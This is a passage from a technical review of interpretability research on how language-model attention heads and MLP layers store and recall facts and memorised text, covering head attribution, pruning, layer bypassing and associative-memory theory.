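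But a head could carry the meaning of "saumons" to the end of the prompt without holding any part of the link to "salmon", which later layers might supply. Recalling a fact also requires more than translation. The model has to get from the Eiffel Tower to a different thing, a city, so copying the idea of the tower would not be enough. Evidence about that step has to come from heads observed during recall.

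### Subject heads, relation heads and their sum

Multiplying a head's output by the last matrix shows how far the head raised or lowered the score of every token. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution (a logit is a token's score before the softmax). *Summing Up the Facts* splits each head's contribution according to the position it came from. If $N$ is the last position and $u_t$ is the vector in the last matrix that scores token $t$, position $j$ contributes

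$$a_{Nj}\,(x_j W_V W_O)\cdot u_t$$

to the score of $t$, apart from a normalisation step that rescales the vectors. The contribution is proportional to the attention weight. If the weight halves and nothing else changes, so does the contribution.

The study mainly tested one model, Pythia-2.8B, using 106 prompts on ten relations. One prompt was "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each relation, the researchers averaged each head's contribution to the right answer, separately for the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. They called a head a subject head if the subject's share was more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. They admit that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Of the ten heads that contributed most to each prompt, 37 per cent were subject heads, 33 per cent relation heads and 30 per cent mixed.

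Subject heads raise the scores of words associated with the subject, often regardless of what the prompt asks. One of them raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads raise the scores of the same countries or sports whichever subject the prompt names, and MLP layers at the last position do much the same.

The paper's main claim is that recall is additive, meaning that several parts of the model each raise the right answer's score for different reasons, and that answer ends up with the highest score because it is the only one they all raise. As an example with invented numbers, suppose one subject head and one relation head respond to the Colosseum prompt, and only four answers are possible.

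| Invented scores | Italy | Rome | Spain | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Sum | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The subject head alone would give Rome the highest probability, because the Colosseum is in Rome and the head does not use the request for a country. The relation head alone would give Spain the highest probability. When the two heads' outputs are added and passed through the softmax, Italy has the highest probability, about 63 per cent, compared with at most about 34 per cent from either head alone.

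The real scores show the same pattern. For the Colosseum prompt, Pythia-2.8B ranks Italy first, Albania second and Rome third, so the runners-up are a wrong country and a fact about the Colosseum that doesn't answer the prompt. Addition can also happen inside a mixed head. In one such head, on the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation's tokens add 1.08 to the score for "games" and 1.03 to the score for "basketball". Jordan's name adds another 0.40 to "basketball", which puts it ahead.

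Across all prompts, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the right answer's score, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLP layers 30 per cent, excluding a few components that lowered the score. The researchers also removed each group's direct contribution in turn. They kept its effect on later layers, because those layers can partly make up for a missing component and hide the damage. All the groups helped, but how much each one mattered depended on the question. Removing subject heads raised the model's loss by 250 per cent on questions about countries but by only 17 per cent on sports questions. Removing relation heads raised it by 710 per cent on questions about countries but by only 11 per cent on questions about nutrients in food.

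If recall is additive, weaker attention could change an answer without altering the stored fact. In the invented example, suppose the subject head's attention to "Colosseum" falls to a fifth and the rest goes to positions that add nothing. Italy then scores 2.4 and Spain still scores 2.5, so the model names the wrong country even though the matrices that turn "Colosseum" into "Italy" and "Rome" haven't changed. Real flattening would weaken the relation head too, so the example doesn't predict which answer a real model would give.

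Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the relation guides subject heads. Geva and colleagues give it a large role in extraction, as do Niwa and colleagues in newer models. *Summing Up the Facts* finds only a handful of cases where a subject head's attention depended on the question in an interpretable way, all involving countries. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can select some information and add up the rest, and the balance may vary between models.

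Model size may be one reason. In Pythia-6.9B, one head attended only to the relation's tokens yet raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the head raised the same sports for everyone. Information about the player had evidently reached the word "sport" before this head read it. So in a larger model, a head that reads from the relation may be passing on a fact about the subject, which makes the position it reads from a less reliable guide to what it carries.

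### Reading a head's output without the vocabulary

In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) point out another limit of direct logit attribution. The method suits heads that act directly on the final scores, but if a later layer has to process a head's output first, that output may look meaningless when converted into token scores.

Their own method is to find other inputs that produce almost the same output from a head. They train a second network, the decoder, to generate candidate inputs from the head's output vector. They then run each candidate through the original model and keep those that produce a vector within a set distance of the first. The vector encodes whatever the remaining inputs have in common. If they are all sentences about John and are otherwise unrelated, the vector encodes John and little else.

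The details a head discards can help show whether it carries words or meanings. Huang and colleagues trained a small transformer to count how often a letter occurs in a string. In the first layer, the vector at the letter encoded both the letter and its count. A head in the second layer then copied the count to the end of the prompt and dropped most of the information about the letter, so strings with different letters but the same count became nearly interchangeable.

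The method was also tested on 26 heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had analysed by hand. These heads help the model finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The method's results differed from the earlier analysis for only three of the heads.

For factual recall, Huang and colleagues studied a small set of important heads in the upper layers of GPT-2 XL. Inputs that produced similar outputs shared abstract knowledge about the subject, and in some cases they showed that the model was about to answer incorrectly. This independently supports the idea that some heads carry facts about a subject and not just its name. The evidence is preliminary, and Huang and colleagues present it as a demonstration that the method works on a larger model, not as a full account of recall.

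### Do the heads themselves hold facts?

A head that carries "Italy" from the Colosseum could be passing on something that MLP layers retrieved, or it could supply the link itself. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, look for the link in the head's weights, without running the model at all. They compute

$$M = E\,W_V W_O\,U$$

where $E$ holds the initial vector of every token and $U$ is the matrix that produces the final scores. $M$ has a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The entry in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris" is the amount by which the head would raise "Paris" if it attended fully to the initial vector of "France".

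To test whether a head implements a relation, the researchers take a list of known pairs, such as countries and capitals, and count how often the second word is among the top 10 entries in the first word's row. For Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary, they use the top 25. A head that passes for at least 15 per cent of the pairs counts as implementing the relation. They tested 20 relations in six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1-70B.

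These scores predict fairly well what heads do when the model runs. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which heads raised "London". The correlation between these results and the scores from the weights was 0.85 for countries and capitals and 0.86 to 0.90 for antonyms, but only 0.46 to 0.49 for products and the companies that make them. Context can change what a head does. For the last letter of a word, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 once the head could attend to the rest of the prompt.

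Elhelo and Geva then switched off the heads with the highest scores for a relation, up to 150 in most models. In one set of results, accuracy on capital cities fell from 97 per cent to zero, while switching off random heads left it at 95. Accuracy on the languages of countries fell from 100 per cent to 8, compared with 96 with random heads off. Performance on control tasks barely changed in either case. The method was less precise for comparatives such as "faster", where accuracy on control tasks also fell, from 92 per cent to 63.

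The weights are better evidence that these heads store capitals than the fall in accuracy, which could also come from losing information the heads were passing on from elsewhere. $M$ includes nothing from the MLP layers, so if "Paris" ranks near the top of the row for "France", the head's own matrices and the token vectors together encode the pairing. Geva and colleagues had found such links in GPT-2 and GPT-J, and this work finds them in much larger models and for more relations. Flattening attention would leave all these links in place.

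The method only covers pairs in which both words are single tokens. This includes "France" and "Paris" but excludes "Eiffel Tower" and most names of people, for which the model has to combine several tokens before it can recall a fact. Capitals are also among the most common facts in any training text. Heads may well hold these frequent pairings and depend on MLP layers for less familiar subjects, but these experiments can't show how recall is divided between the two.

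### How well "lexical" and "semantic" fit

Token induction heads match lexical-level links well, because they work on random tokens, which have no meaning to use. Concept induction heads match semantic-level links well, because what they carry can be expressed in another language. The word "lexical" is used inconsistently, though. Feucht and colleagues call what concept heads copy lexical information, following psychologists who describe a "lexical route" in reading that goes straight from a whole word to its meaning. In Zare Zade and colleagues' terms, those would be the semantic heads.

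Subject heads and relation heads differ in which tokens they attend to, and either kind could respond to a word or to a meaning. *Summing Up the Facts* tested its subject heads on vectors that early layers had already enriched, and left out facts that may depend on the name itself, such as the link between "Michael" and "male", which makes a purely word-level explanation less likely. But the study used one wording for each relation and didn't replace names with descriptions, so it can't show whether the same heads would respond to a subject under another name.

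Heads that link "France" to "Paris" are hard to classify as carrying words or meanings. The token "France" is enough to trigger the link, which makes it lexical, but the link is also a fact about the world. The labels in the literature can also be misleading. Elhelo and Geva call this a relation head because it implements the relation between a country and its capital, while *Summing Up the Facts* would probably call it a subject head because it reads from the country.

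Some heads may help with a fact largely by coincidence. One mixed head in Pythia-2.8B seems to specialise in transport and things people consume, yet it is among the most important heads for questions about sports and countries. The researchers attribute this to overlapping vocabularies. For example, "Golf" is both a sport and a Volkswagen model, and "track" is used in both athletics and railways.

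## Attention on memorised passages, and what happens when heads are switched off

A model can recite a passage only if something in the opening identifies it, and unusual words would identify it well. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) describes an attention head that seems to pick out such words. Stoehr and colleagues studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, and found 442 paragraphs in its training data that it had memorised. Given the first 50 tokens of any of these, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly.

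They then measured how much attention each head in layer 1, near the bottom of the network, gave to each token of the opening when the model began its continuation. For head 2, attention and token frequency had a correlation of -0.97, so the rarer the token, the more attention it received. In a sign-up notice for a political newsletter, this head gave more attention to "Subscribe", "Washington" and "email", while most other heads in the layer gave more to punctuation and common words. A token's rarity doesn't depend on its context, and vectors this low in the network contain little context, so this is about as close as the research has come to a purely word-level link.

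A single word can also strongly affect the output. Replacing "email" with a random token cut the correct continuation by 45 tokens out of 50, although "email" came about 20 tokens before the continuation. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature to look the passage up.

That idea is still a hypothesis. The head's preference for rare tokens was measured across all the paragraphs, memorised or not, so it may favour rare tokens in any text. A separate analysis of which weights most affected the recited passages tied the head to memorisation. It pointed to the head's value matrix, which affects what the head copies, not where it reads. Many other components were involved too.

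Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, later reported a similar result for the Pythia models. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling one attention head was enough to stop the model reciting the sampled sequences. Yet when they traced how the models had learned those sequences, they found most of the learning in MLP layers, especially the lower ones. Perhaps the MLP layers store the passages and the head supplies the information needed to find them. Disabling a head so early in the network may also disrupt much else, and Eichin and colleagues say it remains unclear how their interventions affect other predictions.

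### Removing the heads a benchmark can spare

Larger models may not depend on a single head, but many of their heads seem redundant for ordinary text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) removed such heads to test whether the models would get worse at reciting memorised passages.

They found the redundant heads by putting a gate on each one and leaving all the model's weights frozen. If a head's output is $z$, the gated output is $bz$, where $b$ is 1 when $\sigma(\alpha) > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. The number $\alpha$ is the only thing that training changes, and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises

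$$\max(0,\; L_{\text{gated}} - L_{\text{full}} - \log r) + \lambda \sum \sigma(\alpha)$$

where $L_{\text{gated}}$ and $L_{\text{full}}$ are the prediction losses with and without the gates, and the sum runs over all heads. The second term pushes every gate towards closing. The first pushes back if closing them makes predictions worse by more than a permitted ratio $r$, which they set to 1, so that any loss of accuracy counts. A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 gives training no slope to follow, so they used the hard gates to make predictions and the smooth $\sigma(\alpha)$ to calculate the updates.

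All gates started open. Training ran for 1,000 steps on small batches from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the researchers kept the setting that did best on its own batch. They then tested the pruned model on a different part of WikiText and on sequences the full model had memorised. A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given its first 16, 32 or 50 tokens, exactly reproduced the same number of tokens that followed.

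The table gives their results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better. The random rows are averages over five random choices of heads.

| Model and heads removed | WikiText perplexity | Memorised, 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, none of 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,590 | 5,540 | 4,800 |
| GPT-2 XL, 729 by gates | 9.16 | 315 | 473 | 1,103 |
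| GPT-2 XL, 729 at random | 146.82 | 140 | 330 | 910 |
| Pythia-2.8B, none of 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 396 by gates | 7.32 | 4,726 | 2,875 | 4,770 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 396 at random | 18.30 | 5,365 | 4,326 | 4,661 |
| Pythia-6.9B, none of 1,024 | 6.90 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 374 by gates | 6.73 | 4,221 | 3,500 | 4,202 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 374 at random | 17.20 | 4,905 | 4,751 | 4,310 |

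With 61 per cent of its heads switched off, GPT-2 XL lost 91.5 per cent of its memorised sequences at 32 tokens and became slightly better at predicting Wikipedia articles. The gates were tuned on Wikipedia articles, which makes the improvement less surprising. The paper doesn't report how this pruned model does on other benchmarks.

Random pruning stopped about as much recitation, but it ruined GPT-2 XL as a language model. The choice of heads therefore matters mainly for keeping the model usable. It may also affect recitation more specifically. At 32 tokens, both Pythia models recited less after gated pruning than after random pruning, even though gated pruning left them much better at predicting ordinary text, so general damage can't explain the whole drop in recitation.

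One set of random-pruning counts for GPT-2 XL is probably a copying error. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro repeated the experiment with gates tuned on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and this time removed 558 heads. Gated pruning left 1,133 memorised sequences at 32 tokens and last-word accuracy of 61.5 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent for the full model. For random pruning, the paper gives 140, 330 and 910 sequences, exactly the same counts as with 729 heads removed. These counts are averages over different random choices of heads, and the number of heads removed also differs, so all three are very unlikely to match. The random counts for the Pythia models do differ between the two experiments, so they are the safer comparison.

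### Sharper attention on memorised text

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also proposed an explanation for why recitation depends on so many heads. A head is saturated when the softmax gives almost all of its attention to one position, so it copies from that position with little mixed in from others. They suggest that many heads doing this at once could together make one next token nearly certain.

They counted a head as saturated at a given position when its largest attention weight exceeded 0.95. They also measured attention entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated and high when it is spread evenly. For example, three positions with shares of 91, 4.5 and 4.5 per cent have an entropy of 0.37, while three equal shares have one of 1.10. They measured the model's confidence by the top-two logit margin, which is the difference between the scores of the two most likely next tokens. The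 table compares memorised sequences with others from the same training data.

| Measure | Pythia-2.8B, full | Pythia-2.8B, pruned | GPT-2 XL, full | GPT-2 XL, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per head, memorised | 2.08 | 3.65 | 1.27 | 3.53 |
| Entropy per head, other text | 2.21 | 3.69 | 1.30 | 3.43 |
| Saturation, memorised relative to other text | 1.40 | 1.22 | 1.76 | 1.32 |
| Logit margin, memorised | 8.79 | 3.60 | 7.68 | 3.86 |
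| Logit margin, other text | 2.01 | 1.86 | 2.02 | 1.76 |

In the full models, saturation was 40 to 76 per cent more common on memorised text. Entropy differed much less, by about 6 per cent in Pythia-2.8B and 2 per cent in GPT-2 XL, so attention to memorised text differs mainly in how often it peaks. Saturated heads also attended to the same position more often.

Pruning narrowed these differences. It cut Pythia-2.8B's margin on memorised text from 8.79 to 3.60, while the margin on other text hardly changed. The top token on memorised text went from being about 6,600 times as likely as the runner-up to about 37 times as likely. It is still much more likely at a typical step, but over dozens of steps there are more chances for another token to be chosen.

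Pruning also had a side effect relevant to flattening, as the surviving heads attended more evenly than the average head had before. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro argue that removing the sharpest heads can't explain this, because entropy played no part in training the gates. But the gates may still have removed mostly sharp heads if those were easier to do without. Some sharp heads might, for instance, attend mainly to the first token and copy little from it.

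The entropy totals show that at least part of the change is real. Before pruning, the entropies of all 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL summed to about 1,528. After pruning, the entropies of the 471 remaining heads summed to 1,664. Entropy is never negative, so those 471 heads can't have totalled more than about 1,528 before pruning. Removing the other heads must therefore have made their attention more even overall, presumably because later heads were now receiving different vectors. The same calculation works for Pythia-2.8B. Recitation could have fallen because heads were missing, because the remaining heads' attention was flatter, or both.

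### What the comparison leaves open

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call their account of the mechanism correlational. Saturation, agreement and confidence fell together, but the researchers didn't reduce saturation alone to see how recitation changed.

Another weakness is that the paper did not match the comparison text to the memorised text for predictability, which it leaves to future work. A model is almost certain of the next token in a memorised passage, but also of the next number in a counting sequence it has never seen. If attention is sharp in both cases, saturation is a sign of predictable text rather than memorised text. The paper also sampled the Pythia sequences from a public list of memorised text that includes repetitive strings. Eichin and colleagues used the same list but first removed code samples and sequences with repeating parts.

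Exact match is a harsh measure too, because one wrong token is enough to fail. If a model had a 93 per cent chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would complete only about 10 per cent of its 32-token continuations without a mistake. Real mistakes aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but a 90 per cent fall in exact matches doesn't mean the model has lost 90 per cent of the text. Eichin and colleagues found that 10 to 20 per cent of the sequences they drew from the list failed the 32-token test even in an unmodified model. Only a few tokens differed, and the researchers suspect that small numerical differences between computers were the cause.

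### Bypassing one attention layer at a time

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) disabled whole attention layers instead of selected heads. They tested two GPT-Neo models (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters) and four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion). For each family, they collected 15,000 passages that models of every size had largely memorised. The GPT-Neo models had to continue a 150-token opening for 50 tokens, and the Pythia models had to continue a 32-token opening for 32 tokens.

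Deleting an attention layer's output can make a model produce gibberish, so the experiment instead made every position in the layer attend only to itself. In the earlier notation, $a_{ii}$ becomes 1 and all other weights become 0. Each head then adds $x_i W_V W_O$, a vector that later layers can still process, but no information passes between positions in that layer.

The effect of bypassing a layer depended on its depth. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, bypassing one of the last layers, from about the 18th of 24 onwards, made recitation much less accurate but barely changed scores on five benchmarks. Bypassing an early layer stopped nearly all recitation but also reduced benchmark scores to chance. The pattern held for all six models, though bypassing a single layer affected recitation less in the larger ones. Bypassing any quarter of the layers together reduced exact recitation almost to zero, and bypassing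 the last quarter lowered benchmark scores the least.

They also derived a limit on how far bypassing can change a layer's result. If $v$ is the last position's vector after a normal layer and $v'$ is the same vector after a bypassed one, then

$$\|v' - v\| \le (1 + \|W\|)\, M\, (1 - a_{nn}) + \text{error}$$

where $a_{nn}$ is the weight the last position gives to itself, $M$ is the largest distance between its input vector and any other position's, and $W$ is a linear approximation to the MLP layer. Bypassing changes little if the position was attending mostly to itself already. A second bound allows changes made in early layers to grow on their way up. This helps to explain why early bypassing is so destructive. But both results are upper limits, and neither refers to memorised text, so they don't explain why recitation should depend on late attention in particular.

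The benchmarks may also make the contrast look sharper than it is. In PIQA, the model chooses the better of two solutions to an everyday problem, and in LAMBADA it supplies one word. Recitation requires up to 50 correct tokens in a row. A small disturbance could therefore ruin recitation while barely changing the scores on PIQA and LAMBADA, even if late attention has no special role in memory. Performance did fall less on PIQA and a set of school science questions than on LAMBADA and another test of language understanding.

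Stoehr and colleagues and Eichin and colleagues link the recitation of memorised passages to low layers, while Menta and colleagues link it to high ones. The findings are compatible, because removing attention at either end of the network makes recitation fail. Low layers may identify the passage, and high layers may bring information about it to the position where the next token is due. Ordinary text also depends heavily on the low layers, but less on the high ones.

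### Memorising with frozen attention

None of these experiments shows where a model stores a passage. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this more directly by controlling which weights could change while a model memorised new text. (This is Jing Huang, not the Huang of *InversionView*.)

One experiment resumed training Pythia-160M from a checkpoint partway through its original training, using the original data with new passages inserted at a fixed rate. The passages came from pages published after the training data was collected, so the model could not have seen them before. Training could change all the weights in one version, only the MLP layers in another, and only the attention heads in a third.

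When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model with frozen attention heads still memorised about 40 tokens on average, about 80 per cent as many as the fully trainable model. Every weight that determines where a head reads or what it copies was fixed before the model was trained on the passage, so the new information must have gone into the MLP layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that MLP layers are strictly necessary for verbatim memorisation, while attention learned from other text can largely be reused.

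Neither partly frozen model could memorise a passage that appeared only once in every 50,000 examples, so adjusting both kinds of layer seems to help when a passage is rarely repeated. The comparison between the two models was uneven, because MLP layers hold 35 per cent of this model's weights and attention heads hold 17 per cent.

Another experiment suggests that attention stores something when it is free to change. The researchers trained a twin model without the new passages, then transferred internal vectors to it from the model that had seen them. In most layers, the twin's own attention or MLP weights could complete the step to the next memorised token in more than half of cases where a transfer worked at all. The figure was only about 30 per cent for the attention of layers 1 and 4 and the MLPs of layers 1 and 3, which had probably changed most to hold the passages.

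Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, find a similar division of roles by swapping weights. They trained one-layer transformers on random strings of 100 ones and zeros, then on a new set of strings until the models had forgotten the first. When they restored the old MLP weights but kept the new attention weights, accuracy on the forgotten strings rose above chance. The attention layer had apparently learned a general way to signal which string was present, and the MLP held the strings. Dong (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, also attributes memorising knowledge mainly to MLP layers, working with attention.

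Huang and colleagues froze the heads in their trained state, so the heads went on selecting positions as before, and the experiment does not show that recitation can do without sharp attention. Nguyen and colleagues also trained models with "attention weights set to zero throughout training", and those models failed to memorise. They call this homogenised attention, which suggests that each head averaged evenly over the earlier positions, although setting the weights to zero could also mean that the heads contributed nothing. In either case, the MLP layers could not memorise the strings without selective attention.

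### Switching off, bypassing and flattening

If MLP layers store a passage and attention helps to retrieve it, pruning and bypassing leave most of the memory in place. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro agree and describe pruning as a measure applied while the model runs rather than as unlearning. Attention smoothing, which raises the attention temperature, also leaves the weights unchanged but alters each head's contribution in a different way.

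| Intervention | What a head adds at position $i$ |
|---|---|
| Switched off | $0$ |
| Bypassed | $x_i W_V W_O$ |
| Flattened completely | $\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} x_j W_V W_O$ |

A flattened head still adds a vector, but that vector contains less information from the position the head would have selected and more from all the others. Later layers then have to process information that the head would normally have left out, which could do more harm than removing the head.

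Mild flattening keeps part of the original signal. Suppose a head gives 95 per cent of its attention to one of 50 positions and divides the rest equally. A temperature of 2 halves all the head's scores, which reduces that share to about 38 per cent. The selected position still receives about 30 times as much attention as any other, but the other positions together now receive most of the total. A head that already spreads its attention evenly would hardly change. So if memorised text does depend on saturated heads, flattening should affect it more than one would expect from pruning the same number of heads at random.

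A temperature that stops recitation might also damage ordinary prediction. The gates removed only heads that the model could spare for a particular kind of text, and Menta and colleagues got their best results by leaving early layers alone. Flattening every head in every layer would also affect the early attention whose loss made models collapse. Pruning results can't show how much flattening would stop recitation without doing too much damage to ordinary prediction.

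### From passages to facts

Reciting a passage also differs from recalling a fact. A model can complete a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" in one step, but a passage takes dozens of steps, and the model predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already produced. One wrong token can therefore lead into a different continuation, but the text already produced also helps the model keep going. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the smallest sets of connected components that start a memorised passage or keep it going, a distinction that doesn't apply to a single-token fact. The sets that start a passage can also keep it going, but those that only keep it going can't start it.

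Some tokens in a recited passage don't come from memory. Huang and colleagues found that the twin model, which had never seen the passages, could correctly predict about a quarter of their memorised tokens. Some tokens depended on nearby grammar rather than on the words that had triggered the recitation. For example, a closing bracket depended on the opening one.

The exact wording of the opening matters less than the rare-token head might suggest. Pythia-6.9B could still continue the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* when "Mr and Mrs Dursley" was changed to "The Dursley family", or when the family's address was changed to Oak Street. Yet changing "proud" to "glad" made it produce a different story. Across the tests, replacing words with related ones was more likely to preserve the recitation than replacing them with random ones, and most memorised tokens depended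 on vectors in the middle layers. Even word-for-word recitation seems to rely partly on links between meanings.

This makes it easy to conclude that a passage is gone when the model has only stopped reciting it from one prompt. Huang and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorised, including one from Stoehr and colleagues that retrains only the 0.1 per cent of weights most involved in the memorisation. They then tried about 1,000 variants of each passage's opening, replacing a word or moving the starting or stopping point. For the two methods that retrain weights, the share of passages the model could still recite in full rose from 22 per cent with the original opening to 56 per cent with the best variant. Trying so many variants makes recovery more likely, and some supplied part of the missing text, but the result still suggests that many of these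 passages were suppressed rather than erased.

The pruning and bypassing experiments offer little direct evidence about the recall of single facts. WikiText perplexity averages over every word of an article, most of which state no fact, and the answer to a LAMBADA question usually depends on the passage in the prompt. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that their benchmarks may not reflect factual recall. The late attention layers that Menta and colleagues could bypass with little loss in performance overlap in depth with those that extract attributes in Geva and colleagues' experiments. Bypassing them might therefore damage factual recall without these benchmarks detecting it, or the model might still reach the answer through its other layers.

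## Theory of where facts are stored and what flattening attention does

Experiments on trained models have found facts in both MLP layers and attention heads, but they can't show how much either could hold or whether recall needs sharp attention. For very small transformers, researchers can answer these questions with proofs, because they can choose every weight.

### A weight matrix as a memory

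Suppose a matrix has to turn the vector for "France" into the vector for "Paris", the one for "Italy" into the one for "Rome", and so on. Write $e_x$ for the vector of an input $x$, $f(x)$ for the word that goes with it, and $u_{f(x)}$ for that word's vector. The simplest way to store the pairs is to add up one outer product for each, which is the grid of numbers obtained by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other:

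$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

If all the vectors have length 1, applying this matrix to "France" gives

$$W e_{\text{France}} = u_{\text{Paris}} + \sum_{x \neq \text{France}} (e_x \cdot e_{\text{France}})\, u_{f(x)} .$$

A matrix that stores pairs this way is called an associative memory. The sum on the right is interference from the other pairs. It is small when the countries' vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the model answers correctly as long as no other word matches the result better than "Paris" does.

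The pair for France is spread across every entry of $W$, but subtracting its outer product would erase it and leave the other pairs intact. If the matrix instead received a faint or mixed version of $e_{\text{France}}$, it might not output "Paris", but the pair would still be stored.

Vectors at right angles to each other cause no interference, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ of them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that random vectors allow many more pairs. With them, a $d \times d$ matrix can store a number of pairs proportional to its $d^2$ entries, apart from logarithmic factors, if no two inputs share an output. The capacity of an MLP layer also grows in proportion to its number of weights. When the researchers trained both kinds of memory on a simple matching task, capacity grew at these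 rates. But different facts can share an output, as when many buildings are in Paris, and a single matrix may then hold as few as $d$ pairs.

### Two places for the same facts

Nichani and colleagues then designed an artificial recall task. Each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token, placed at random among noise tokens, and ends with a marker. The model must produce the answer for that subject and relation. Different relations never share an answer, so an answer to a question about capitals, for example, is never also an answer to one about presidents.

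They constructed two one-layer transformers that solve this task perfectly. In both, the queries and keys filter out the noise. Each head gives a score of about $\beta$, a large constant, to the tokens in its own set of subjects and relations, and a score near zero to everything else, so nearly all its attention goes to the tokens in its set.

One of the two transformers has no MLP layer. The value and output matrices of one head turn "France" into the sum of all the answers about France, such as its capital and its president. Another head's matrices turn "capital" into the sum of all capitals. Only "Paris" appears in both sums, so it gets the highest score. *Summing Up the Facts* describes very similar addition in Pythia-2.8B. In this transformer, the addition is enough for perfect recall.

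In the other transformer, attention only copies the vectors for "France" and "capital" and adds them together. The MLP layer then maps this sum to "Paris", so it holds all the facts.

For suitable sizes, both designs need a number of weights roughly proportional to the number of facts, and Nichani and colleagues prove that no model can succeed with far fewer. They also trained many small transformers on the task and found that the number of facts a model could learn grew in proportion to its total number of weights, whatever its shape. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, a model could still answer almost perfectly with fewer MLP weights if it had more attention weights, or the reverse, as long as it kept enough attention weights to filter out the noise.

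The task therefore doesn't require facts to be stored in one kind of layer, which fits the finding that trained language models use both. But a one-layer transformer has no MLP layer before its attention, so it can't reproduce the enrichment of the subject that Geva and colleagues describe. Nichani and colleagues leave open to what extent larger models use similar constructions, and whether anyone can tell which kind of layer holds a particular fact.

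They also analysed how a simplified version of the model learns when there are many more subjects than relations. It learns to use the relation before the subject, so for a while it answers a question about the capital of France with a random capital. A trained model that lost its link to the subject but kept its link to the relation might make similar guesses, although the analysis covers learning, not flattening.

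### Recall from associated words

Filtering matters in that task because most of the prompt is noise. A model may need less filtering when many words in the prompt point to the same answer.

Language models do seem to respond to such words, sometimes in a way that contradicts the sentence's meaning. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 and Google's small Gemma-2B model a prompt that denied that the Eiffel Tower is in Chicago and then asked which city it is in. Both models answered "Chicago". A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model did the same after eight repetitions of the denial.

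The researchers also tested the effect on 21,919 factual prompts by adding an instruction not to think of a particular wrong answer. Models then preferred that wrong answer more often, and repeating the instruction strengthened the effect. Mentioning a related word, such as "France" when the wrong answer was "French", could also have this effect, so the models weren't just copying the answer from the prompt. The models were small by present standards, and the researchers did not test commercial ones.

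To study this kind of recall, Jiang and colleagues devised a task in which every token stands for a string of binary features. The prompt contains tokens similar to the answer but never the answer itself. For example, if the answer is 101, the tokens that differ from it in one feature are 001, 111 and 100. Suppose the prompt contains each of these once, and each votes for every token one feature away from it. The votes are then as follows.

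| Token in the prompt | Votes for |
|---|---|
| 001 | 101, 011, 000 |
| 111 | 101, 011, 110 |
| 100 | 101, 000, 110 |

The answer gets three votes, and no other token gets more than two. A value matrix can hold all these links as an associative memory, with several inputs for each output:

$$W_V = \sum_t e_t \Big(\sum_{t' \in N(t)} e_{t'}\Big)^\top$$

where $N(t)$ is the set of tokens one feature away from $t$. Attention only has to count the tokens in the prompt, which it can do by giving each of them an equal share. In the proof, the query and key matrices are therefore zero. Jiang and colleagues show that this transformer's error rate can be as low as one likes if the prompt is long enough.

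This shows that flat attention does not always prevent recall. The attention scores are all zero, so dividing them by a temperature changes nothing. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* describes another transformer that recalls facts with flat attention.

The proof assumes that every token in the prompt is informative and that the token vectors are at right angles to each other. When Jiang and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on noisier versions of the task, the value matrices still resembled the one in the proof, and replacing them with the constructed matrices reduced accuracy only slightly. But when only one group of tokens was informative, the trained models learned to attend more to that group. An ordinary factual prompt probably falls between these two cases, with several words that suggest the answer and others that don't.

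### Memorising with attention alone

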